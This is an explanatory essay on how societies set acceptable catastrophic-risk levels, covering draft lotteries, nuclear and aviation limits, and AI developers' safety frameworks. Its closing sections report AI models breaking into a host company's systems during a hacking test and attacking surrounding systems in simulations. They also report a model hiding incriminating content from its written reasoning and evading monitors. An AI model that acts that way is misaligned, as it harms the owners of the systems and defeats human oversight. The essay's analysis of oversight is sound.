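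In practice governments combine selection by officials with lotteries, and the combination can mislead. *Casting Lots* (Filler and Brown, 2005) argues that officials make nonrandom decisions before a lottery that have important effects on who gains, and that the lottery masks these decisions. The 1969 draft lottery set the order of call among men between 19 and 25 who had no deferment. Draft boards could still grant deferments, so a man with a deferment did not need a lucky number. Viewers saw every birthday go into the same bowl, but they did not see the decisions that had kept some men out of the pool.

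*Tragic Allocation Challenges in the COVID-19 Era*, by Perry and Zarsky, adds that a lottery "flattens" the process and makes the personal stories of the people involved less prominent. It also lets the person in charge keep a clean conscience, which Perry and Zarsky count as an advantage for doctors under great strain. Fumagalli is less sympathetic, because whoever decides to hold a lottery remains responsible for leaving the matter to chance. A draft official has a weaker claim to relief from guilt than an exhausted doctor, since he has months to plan.

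When claims are roughly equal, Perry and Zarsky often prefer a queue. Before 1970 the American draft worked somewhat like one, calling the oldest eligible men first. Men moved toward the front as they aged and left the line at 26. Such a queue treats men alike over a lifetime if the army needs the same number every year, but if a war breaks out suddenly, it sends whoever happens to be 25.

The public mostly dislikes lotteries, at least for medical care. In *Lottery or Triage?*, Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 15,380 people in 14 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read about a clinic with 500 vaccine doses for 1,000 nurses. The clinic either drew names from a container or had an independent committee of physicians pick the nurses who would benefit most. Each person saw one version and rated how appropriate it was from 0 to 100. The lottery averaged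 37 and the committee 61, and the committee scored higher in every country. The lottery's average ranged from 21 in Chile to 62 in India.

The experiment included the comparison that Anand's survey on coin tosses lacked. But the nurses' committee, unlike draft boards, was made up of experts who had no connection with the clinic and did not know any of the nurses. The experiment also concerned who should get a benefit, and people may feel differently about sharing out a danger, where it is easier to resent exemptions for the well connected. An experiment that compared a lottery with a local draft board might well reverse the result.

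### Paying people to serve

The state could use a market to decide who serves, either by letting men pay to stay at home or by paying people enough that they volunteer.

When the quota is fixed, letting some men buy their way out moves the danger onto others. In the invented country above, if 400,000 of the two million men paid to avoid the draft, the remaining 1.6 million would still have to supply 200,000 soldiers. The chance of serving would rise from 10 percent to 12.5 percent for the men who could not afford the fee.

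Paying volunteers avoids this, because everyone who serves has agreed to. Nixon wanted to move to a volunteer force even as he set up the lottery. The last draft was in effect in February 1973, according to Iyer's *Automatic military draft registration takes effect in December*, and the United States has relied on volunteers since.

Relying on volunteers also makes the cost of an army easier to see. Suppose the army has to offer $60,000 a year to fill its ranks with volunteers but can pay draftees $25,000. A draftee who would not have served for less than $60,000 then bears at least $35,000 a year of the cost himself, and that amount does not appear in any budget. With volunteers, the government must ask the legislature for the full wage, so legislators have to consider the cost when they decide how large the army should be.

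Critics object that paying people to enlist shifts the danger toward poorer families and places with fewer jobs, an objection also made to paying kidney donors. High entry standards would weaken this effect by turning away many of the poorest applicants, and generous pay would attract people who have other choices.

A volunteer army also has a political drawback. Its full wages appear in the budget, but most families face no risk of losing a son or daughter in a war, so fewer voters have a personal reason to ask whether the war is worth it. A draft lottery gives many more families that reason, though men whose numbers are unlikely to be called lose most of it once the numbers are drawn.

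### The draft that remains in American law

The United States still keeps a register for a draft. Nearly all male citizens and male immigrants must register at 18, but women do not have to. The Selective Service System can use the register to supply soldiers only in a national emergency, and only if the president and Congress authorize it. According to EBSCO's *Military draft and randomness*, officials would then fill one barrel with dates and another with numbers and draw from both, which is close to Tukey's principle of two random steps. After the draw, they would excuse men who were unfit to serve.

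Millions of men have never registered for the US draft, and a December 2025 act of Congress requires the Selective Service System to register them from federal records, according to Military Times' *Automatic registration for US military draft-eligible men to begin in December* (2026). The agency's *Strategic Plan 2026–2030* (2026) schedules this for December 2026 and ends its manual efforts to make men comply. The agency sent draft rules to the White House on March 30, 2026, and withdrew them on July 23 without explanation. Hasbrouck (2026), in *Selective Service Withdraws Proposed Rules for 'Automatic' Draft Registration*, thinks the White House wanted to avoid attention to an unpopular draft during an unpopular war with Iran. Hasbrouck campaigns against the draft and went to prison in the 1980s for organizing resistance to registration, and the withdrawal could have had a more routine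 cause. He says the law takes effect on December 19, 2026. As of November 27, the agency had published no details of the program, according to the anti-draft group COMD's *Automatic Registration for a Military Draft?!* (2026).

Hasbrouck reports that the agency's exercises in January 2026 gave priority to a different kind of draft, a "special-skills" draft that might call up welders, linguists, air traffic controllers and cybersecurity specialists of either sex, up to age 45. This would choose people by their usefulness, much as Fumagalli would give a treatment to the person with the strongest claim. It would also put the greatest risk on people who had trained for a useful trade, and would need a separate argument for why they owe more than everyone else.

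### The cutoff

The lottery gave each man his number, but officials chose the cutoff of 195, which the Selective Service called the Administrative Processing Number, so that the military would have enough men for the year. If the military had needed half as many, a man with number 150 would have stayed home.

Men misjudged their risk because they knew their place in line but not where the cutoff would fall, which depended on how many soldiers the government decided to send. According to The Harvard Crimson, many men with numbers in the top third felt safe and gave up their deferments. State draft directors warned them that no number was a guarantee. New York's director said it would be "perfectly ridiculous" to promise even number 365 that he would not be called.

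A fair draft lottery can share out the danger of a small war or a disastrous one equally well, so it cannot help a government decide how much danger to accept. Citizens chosen by lot to set a limit on the risk from AI would still need reasons for choosing one number over another.

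## Nuclear power and aviation: agencies that publish a number

The agencies that regulate reactors and airliners publish a figure for how likely a disaster is allowed to be. They base it partly on the risks people already tolerate and partly on what engineers can achieve.

### Reading consent from accident statistics

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr argued that society had already found acceptable balances between a technology's benefits and its deaths through trial, error and correction, so an analyst could infer the acceptable level of risk from the historical record. Starr compared activities by deaths per hour of exposure and by their monetary value to the people involved. He concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from ones that others impose on them. He also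 found that the accepted risk rose with about the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues replied in 1978 with a survey. Seventy-six members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. They saw little relation between the current risks and benefits, and they thought most of the risks were too high. They allowed more risk for more benefit only when they described how safe each activity ought to be. Past tolerance is therefore poor evidence of consent. People may live with a danger because nobody told them about it, as with the haemophilia patients of the early 1980s, or because they had no alternative.

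A sample of 76 members of one organization cannot represent a country, and people can tell a researcher that everything should be safer without giving anything up. Starr's evidence at least came from choices that involved real trade-offs. But his method needs a long series of accidents that society survives and learns from, so it gives no guidance on a disaster too large for society to go through repeatedly.

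### How 0.1 percent became the American goal

In 1954 Congress required "adequate protection" of the public from reactors and left regulators to decide what that meant. For the next two decades engineers designed plants to withstand the worst accidents they thought credible and added further layers of protection. Nobody calculated the remaining risk, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has licensed American reactors since the mid-1970s.

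A 1975 federal study supplied the first method for calculating a nuclear plant's accident risk. Engineers list the events that could start an accident and multiply the frequency of each by the chance that every safeguard fails. Suppose a plant loses outside electricity once in ten years, its backup generators all fail one time in 1,000, and the staff fail to restore power in time one time in ten. The core, which holds the fuel, would then overheat by this route once in 100,000 years. Engineers add the frequencies of all such routes to get the plant's total risk.

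In March 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Little radiation escaped, but two official inquiries told the NRC to explain what level of safety it was aiming for. In 1980 its advisory committee of outside experts proposed a first set of numbers, based partly on a comparison with coal. Pollution from a coal plant was thought to kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated. The committee proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and should aim for fewer than two.

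Starr, by then at the industry's Electric Power Research Institute, suggested an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 a year on each person's risk, roughly the risk of routine living, and a far lower target for designers. He also argued that owners' fear of losing an expensive plant would often make them more careful than public safety required.

The NRC held two workshops in 1981, published a proposal for comment in 1982, tried out a revised version for two years and adopted its final goals in August 1986. The general aim is that a plant should add no significant risk to its neighbours' lives and should be about as safe as other ways of generating electricity, or safer. Two numbers define success:

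- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Americans at the time had about a 1-in-2,000 chance each year of dying in an accident and a 1-in-500 chance of dying of cancer. The goals allow 0.1 percent of those risks, or about 1 in 2 million a year for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for cancer death. The commissioners chose 0.1 percent because they thought it low enough that people living nearby would have no special reason to worry. They added that a somewhat higher figure would not necessarily be significant, so the limit is a judgement rather than a threshold for harm.

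#### From a neighbour's risk to a reactor's

A limit on cancer deaths within ten miles of a plant is hard to use when designing a pump, so the NRC also sets two substitute targets. Severe core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A large early release, in which radiation escapes before people nearby can evacuate, should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years.

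The limit on large early releases, 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year, allows the containment building to fail in one core accident out of ten. It also meets the goal for prompt deaths if a large early release would kill fewer than one in 20 of the people within a mile, because 1 in 100,000 multiplied by 1 in 20 is 1 in 2 million. With about 100 reactors in the United States, the limit on core damage, 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, permits roughly one severe accident a century.

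The NRC treats the American reactor figures as guidelines in its own documents, although *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, describes them as requirements that operators must show they meet. A plant gets its licence by complying with detailed regulations, and the NRC uses the figures to judge whether those regulations are strict enough and whether an improvement is worth ordering. In 1990 the commissioners decided that the risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. They also refused to hold new designs to a core-damage limit ten times stricter, although the industry had adopted that target for itself. France uses the stricter figure, according to Behrens and Özcan.

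The NRC's advisers pointed out in 1985 that the goals limit the risk to each neighbour but not the number of neighbours. A plant near a city could therefore meet the same figures as one in a desert while threatening many more people, though the NRC separately encourages remote sites. The goals also set no limit on contaminated land, and they exclude sabotage because the commissioners saw no basis for measuring its risk.

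### Britain's middle band

In 1987 Sir Frank Layfield, who had chaired a long public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, recommended that Britain's safety regulator publish the risks it regarded as tolerable. The regulator did so the next year. Its scheme has three bands. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the current boundaries for a member of the public near a nuclear plant. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

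Between the two, the risk is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. British courts have read this phrase since 1949 to mean that an operator must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose 2,000 people near a plant each face a risk of death of 1 in 100,000 a year, which amounts to 0.8 expected deaths over 40 years. A new cooling system would halve the risk, preventing 0.4 deaths. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £800,000. A system that costs £3 million would therefore fail an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. But British regulators have multiplied the benefit by factors between about 2 and 10, using larger factors for greater dangers. With a factor of 5, the operator must spend up to £4 million, so it has to buy the system.

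The middle band keeps pressure on a company that has already met the limit, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to see how strict the regulator is, because the regulator's decisions depend on what is practicable at each site. Behrens and Özcan note that this is why numerical limits matter less in Britain than in the United States.

### One in a billion

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) best-known figure is for aircraft parts. According to Koessler and colleagues, the chance of a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. At that rate, a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year would have each type of failure about once in 20 years.

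According to regulators' guidance, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours when regulators drew up the standard, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of those accidents, or one in 10 million hours. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. They then assumed, acknowledging that the number was arbitrary, that about 100 different failures could destroy an airliner, and divided the allowance equally among them. Like Starr, they treated the existing accident rate as the most that a new design may add. But aviation has become much safer since then, because investigators study each crash and regulators order changes.

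Aviation's one-in-a-billion standard protects passengers only if engineers classify failures correctly. Boeing rated a false activation of new flight-control software on its 737 MAX as less than catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would correct the problem within seconds. The standard therefore did not apply, and the software relied on a single sensor. Crashes of two MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA had left much of the safety review to Boeing employees.

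### Larger disasters, lower frequencies

A limit on each person's risk does not distinguish between an accident that kills one person and one that kills a thousand. Some regulators therefore also use a societal risk curve, a line on a graph that shows, for each death toll, the maximum frequency they allow for accidents that kill at least that many people. The British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed a similar line for reactors in 1967, using the amount of radioactive iodine released in place of deaths.

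In 2001 Britain's regulator declared that a single industrial site should not have more than a 1-in-5,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 people or more. It based the figure on the risk the public had apparently been willing to tolerate around the oil and gas installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. To extend the limit to accidents that kill a million people, someone has to choose how steeply the tolerable chance should fall as the number of deaths rises.

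In the simplest version, the permitted frequency is inversely proportional to the death toll. The limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths becomes 1 in 100 million a year for a million deaths, which is 20,000 times as many. At every death toll, the permitted frequency multiplied by the number of deaths is 0.01 deaths a year.

The Netherlands used a steeper line for hazardous sites, as a reference value that local authorities could exceed if they justified it. The permitted yearly frequency of an accident is 1 in 1,000 divided by the square of the death toll. An accident that kills ten people may happen once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 100 may happen once in 10 million years. For a million deaths, the formula gives once in 1,000 trillion years.

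In 1980 the NRC's advisers proposed a rule between the two. It would raise the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident with 1,000 deaths would count as much as about 4,000 deaths in separate accidents. The table applies all three slopes to the British starting point and shows the actual Dutch rule in the last column.

| Deaths | British point, in proportion | British point, power of 1.2 | British point, square | Dutch rule |
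|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 182,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 725 million | 1 in 2 trillion | 1 in 1,000 trillion |

At a million deaths, the Dutch limit is 10 million times stricter than the proportional British one. Its starting point is 500 times stricter, and its steeper slope accounts for the remaining factor of 20,000. Neither country designed its rule for a disaster of that size, and no record of accidents could confirm that a site met either limit.

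Measurement cannot settle which slope is right. A proportional line gives every death equal weight, however many people die in the same event. A steeper line gives more weight to deaths in large disasters, so society spends more to prevent one of them than to prevent a death on the road. Linnerooth-Bayer, in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, asks whether officials already overreact to rare and dramatic dangers while neglecting cars and smoking, and points out that most premature deaths do not occur in collective disasters.

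Supporters of a steeper line can answer that a disaster can overwhelm hospitals, empty a region or end a community, while the same number of deaths in separate accidents would not. Estimates are also least reliable for the rarest events, which is a reason to leave a larger margin there. This second argument rests on uncertainty in the estimates, so it would weaken if the models improved.

In about 1980, the American company General Atomics proposed two alternative limits, a thousandfold apart, for accidents with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years. Its "balanced" policy allowed 100 delayed cancer deaths, and its "emphasized" policy allowed 0.1.

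Choosing the slope is a question of values, and as Persad argued, experts have no special authority on such questions. The legal scholars Gillette and Krier (1990) argue in *Risk, Courts, and Agencies* that agencies have failings of their own. They are just as sceptical of participatory democracy, so their argument weakens the case for leaving the slope to experts but does not show who should choose it.

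### After Fukushima, and since 2025

In March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami flooded most of its backup generators. Three reactor cores melted. Multiplying failure rates works badly here, because one wave disabled safeguards that are supposed to fail separately. A limit per reactor also omits the chance that several reactors at one site will fail together.

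Nobody died promptly of radiation at Fukushima, but more than 150,000 people left their homes, and officials later attributed about 2,300 deaths in the prefecture to the strain of evacuation and displacement. Almost none of this harm would count against the American health goals. Japan's new regulator responded in 2013 with a goal that addresses contaminated land. For each reactor, the chance of releasing more than 100 terabecquerels of radioactive caesium, about a hundredth of what Fukushima released, should be no more than one in a million per year.

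The NRC ordered American plants to add emergency equipment but did not change its safety goals. In 2012 its staff offered the commissioners three options for dealing with the economic damage from accidents, including a new policy on damage to property. Most of the advisory committee wanted to explore larger changes. In 2013 the commissioners chose only to update the cost-benefit guidance, and ruled that economic harm should not have the same standing as public health. According to the NRC's history, the 1986 policy statement had not changed by August 2025.

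Operating experience gives some reason to doubt the estimates behind such figures. Severe core damage has happened about once in 4,000 reactor-years worldwide, counting only the five worst cases (one reactor at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima). The American benchmark is once in 10,000. Five events are a small sample, and four of the reactors were outside the United States, but the record hardly suggests that regulators have overestimated the danger.

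In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to speed up licensing and adopt "science-based radiation limits", as part of a plan to quadruple American nuclear power. In July 2026 the agency proposed to drop the rule that facilities must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", while keeping the maximum doses unchanged. *Regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the agency would replace the rule with precautions that become stricter as workers' doses approach the limits. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, described the change as "removing the ambiguity" without lowering the standard.

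Much like the middle band in Britain, the old rule pushed operators to reduce radiation doses below the limit when they reasonably could. (The NRC had removed similar wording from its safety goals in 1983.) If the new precautions put less pressure on operators, doses could rise while every published limit stays the same. The NRC argues that the limits are already well below the levels associated with health effects. That is a reason to think any harm would be small, but other scientists assume that cancer risk rises with dose even at low levels.

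Other changes give risk calculations a larger part in licensing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal that may be the most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation. It would apply to existing plants as well as new ones and use more "risk-informed" methods (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). If regulators remove fixed requirements and rely more on estimated risk, an error in the estimate does more damage.

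The NRC has already finalized a narrower rule. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that companies may now support their applications with data from reactors that the energy and defense departments have tested, but must still identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The regulator doesn't assume that evidence from one version of a reactor holds for the next, even though reactors are well understood.

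### What the method needs

AI developers cannot yet produce estimates of this kind that a regulator could rely on. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought nuclear and aviation representatives together with AI companies. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports two main obstacles. Frontier models are new and keep changing, so there is little data on past incidents. They are also general-purpose, so it is hard to list the ways they could cause harm.

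Some participants objected that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing limits for it. The history partly supports them. Farmer proposed his line eight years before a method existed for estimating the full risk of a plant, and the NRC published goals in 1986 that it did not trust enough to use for licensing. A government could likewise set a limit on AI risk before anyone could check whether a model met it.

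Nuclear engineers could count how often pumps, valves and generators failed in ordinary industry, and they knew the physics of overheating fuel. An analyst estimating the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic would instead need to know how many people would attempt an attack, how often a model would give them decisive help despite its safeguards, and how often they would then succeed. If each figure could be ten times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction. That range would be useless for deciding whether a model met a limit of 1 in 100 million. Copies of a model also share the same flaws, so if one copy is used to check another, both might fail at once, as the generators at Fukushima did.

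The NRC was able to leave sabotage out of its goals and handle it through separate security rules, but misuse is one of the main ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so a limit that left it out would miss much of the danger. Koessler and colleagues regard current estimates of AI risk as highly unreliable. They recommend that companies use a risk limit to help choose which AI abilities should trigger safeguards, and then rely mainly on tests of those abilities. The NRC's core-damage figure similarly stands in for a risk to neighbours that nobody can measure directly. But the NRC can roughly calculate how many neighbours a damaged core would kill, and nobody has a comparable calculation for an AI model that passes or fails a test.

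## AI companies' own risk thresholds

No regulator publishes a figure for frontier AI like the NRC's for reactors, so AI companies choose their own limits. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the thresholds at which a model's severe risks, unless sufficiently reduced, "would be deemed intolerable". According to Koessler and colleagues, the wording allowed a company to define its thresholds by estimated risk, by what a model can do, by its safeguards or by other factors. The companies mostly listed dangerous abilities and promised extra safeguards for models that reached them, rather than stating what yearly chance of a catastrophe they would accept.

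Twelve companies had published frameworks of this kind by 2025, and California now requires the largest developers to publish one. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that companies use their thresholds differently. Some, such as Meta, use a threshold as the point at which to withhold a model or stop work on it. Anthropic and OpenAI use thresholds more as a series of steps, with stricter safeguards at each one.

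### One framework, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which was still in use when the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI closely tracks an ability only if it could plausibly lead to such harm in a way that staff can measure, that people could not have managed with the tools of 2021, and that would be immediate or impossible to repair. The three areas that meet this test are biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research.

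Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In hacking, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

To assess a model against its risk thresholds, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version that rarely refuses requests, because it wants to know what a determined attacker could get the model to do. It can add slower checks, such as laboratory studies or tests by human experts. OpenAI treats the results as a minimum estimate of the model's capabilities, since better tools may later reveal more.

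Under its own policy, OpenAI cannot release a model it rates High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI is supposed to "halt further development" until it has specified good enough ones. Staff write a report on how harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. A group of OpenAI leaders reviews the report and makes a recommendation, top management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

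OpenAI's risk threshold is therefore incomplete, because it specifies how severe a harm must be to count but not what probability of such harm is acceptable. "Sufficiently minimize" could mean an annual chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers' frameworks seldom explain how to combine risks. A model could pass separate assessments in biology, hacking and AI research without anyone having judged its total risk.

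### Stating the risk itself

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for a company to set a limit on risk directly. A company that sets its limit in advance will find it harder to declare whatever risk a finished model carries acceptable when rivals are close behind. A limit on risk also lets the company compare dangers and spend its safety budget where it does the most good, which it cannot do using test scores in biology and hacking. Engineers can also replace one safeguard with a better one, as long as the risk stays under the limit.

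A company can derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. Suppose it accepts an added 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills thousands of people. It estimates that 50 groups a year will attempt one, and that its model without safeguards would give each group an extra 1-in-1,000 chance of success. The added risk is about 5 percent a year, or 500 times the limit, so the safeguards must prevent 499 of every 500 of these extra successful attacks. A weaker model that gave each group an extra 1-in-500,000 chance would meet the limit without safeguards, so the company would set its capability threshold at about that level.

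The inputs to these risk calculations are mostly guesses. If 500 groups try to cause a catastrophe instead of the assumed 50, the same safeguards allow ten times the accepted risk. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. American blood banks did something similar in 1983 when they put the risk of AIDS infection at one per million patients. Whoever sets the limit also has to weigh possible harms against benefits and the cost of safeguards.

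Until estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform a company's decisions but not determine them. They encourage companies to start experimenting with limits now, but call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define them.

Their advice to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now assumes that abilities are much easier to measure than risks. That becomes less true as models approach the thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in its log of policy changes that it had become increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic (2026)). Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to pin down, and it revised the definition in April and again in July. A model now crosses the threshold if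 it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the speed of progress. In Anthropic's illustration, a year that would have brought a ninefold gain would bring an 81-fold one. The July version adds that even a dramatic contribution from AI does not count if other factors slow progress enough to keep the overall rate steady.

### Twelve frameworks, graded

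In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They gave each company a score on each criterion, with a supporting quotation and a suggested improvement.

Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept, because the frameworks use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without attaching measurable conditions. A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored only 54 percent.

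The scores measure companies' written policies, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. The graders also work at SaferAI, a nonprofit whose staff helped write the standard they applied, and a different standard would have produced different scores. But the finding on risk tolerance hardly depends on the weighting, since anyone can check whether the documents state a probability.

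### What the latest versions changed

Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". It dropped that promise in a February 2026 rewrite. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8 and separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own, because if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

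Anthropic took on new duties in exchange. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which must describe the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated safety official approve each report. The company also publishes a list of safety goals, but these are "not hard commitments". It has also stopped listing in advance the safeguards that future models will need. Instead, it states what a developer should be able to argue convincingly, for example that small groups of users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

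GovAI, the research centre where Koessler and colleagues wrote their paper, judged in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it was better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would not follow. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and noted that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

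Smaller changes to a company's rules can also matter. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its stricter security standard to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it applied that standard to a model for the first time. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that users who got past its filters were a greater danger. That may well be right, but the company could change the rule without anyone else's agreement.

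The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped the categories "low" and "medium". Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would release no model with more than a "medium" risk. That rule applied to the risk left after safeguards, so OpenAI had to grade the remaining risk. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, saying it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm.

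Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later. In September 2025, the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* added a threshold for models that could be used to manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes settings. The company already prepared safety cases, which are structured arguments with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use, before public releases. It now also requires them before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Ziosi and colleagues caution that safety cases were designed for mature technologies and may create false confidence where many of the dangers are unknown.

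### How a rising baseline loosens the limit

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds compared with a chosen baseline. If that baseline includes the risk from models already released, small increases can compound. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, and each company may release a model if it raises the existing chance by no more than a tenth. If every release adds the full tenth, the first brings the chance to 1.1 in 1,000, and the next company measures from there. After 25 releases, all within the rule, the chance is above 1 in 100, a tenfold increase that nobody decided was acceptable.

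A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI compares a model's help in making biological weapons with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 in one of its weapons thresholds. But both companies also let competitors' conduct affect how much protection they provide. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must announce the change, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the other developer. For example, if the other developer's safeguards stop 90 percent of dangerous requests, OpenAI could go from stopping 99 percent to stopping 91 percent and still be more protective. Only the condition on overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

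Anthropic's policy has stricter procedures for arguments based on comparisons with competitors. If such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the decision. The Trust has no financial stake in the company and appoints some of its directors. Anthropic must also say when it considers the absolute risk from its models significant, even if its own contribution is small. It promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if all of them have strong safeguards. The promise does not cover a close race with competitors that lack strong safeguards. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

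Counting only the added risk is reasonable in some cases. If anyone can download a model that gives the same dangerous help, one company's refusal protects few people. This argument is much weaker for a new model that can do more than any other, because attackers have no equivalent to turn to. Each leading company can also claim that a less careful rival would fill the gap, but they cannot all be right. Stelling and colleagues found several companies measuring their risk against competitors and warned that this could lower standards across the industry.

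### Anthropic holds back Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave it to selected organizations to find and fix flaws in their own software, under a program called Project Glasswing.

Anthropic's policy didn't require this restriction, because none of its four thresholds covers hacking. They cover familiar chemical and biological weapons, new ones, AI systems that might sabotage the organizations relying on them, and automated research. The company had clarified the policy that month to say that it could pause a model for reasons beyond those listed. The Mythos decision shows that a company can be more careful than its written rules require.

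The restriction on models of this class lasted about two months. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Because there was no threshold for hacking, those safeguards did not have to meet any published standard.

### OpenAI reaches Critical

OpenAI did have a published threshold for hacking. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements. OpenAI was already dealing with an incident in which another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test.

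OpenAI gave more detail on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped part of its training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run of that type. It had also begun to monitor all of Astra's work with software tools, which used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work itself. The company promised to revise the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

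OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack that took control of the computer running it. The announcement also concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI released Astra broadly two days later, but at first limited its most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

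Some of the published evidence supports that conclusion. Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and other filters backed up those refusals. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra was better at keeping incriminating material out of its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. None of the announcements estimated the remaining likelihood of severe harm.

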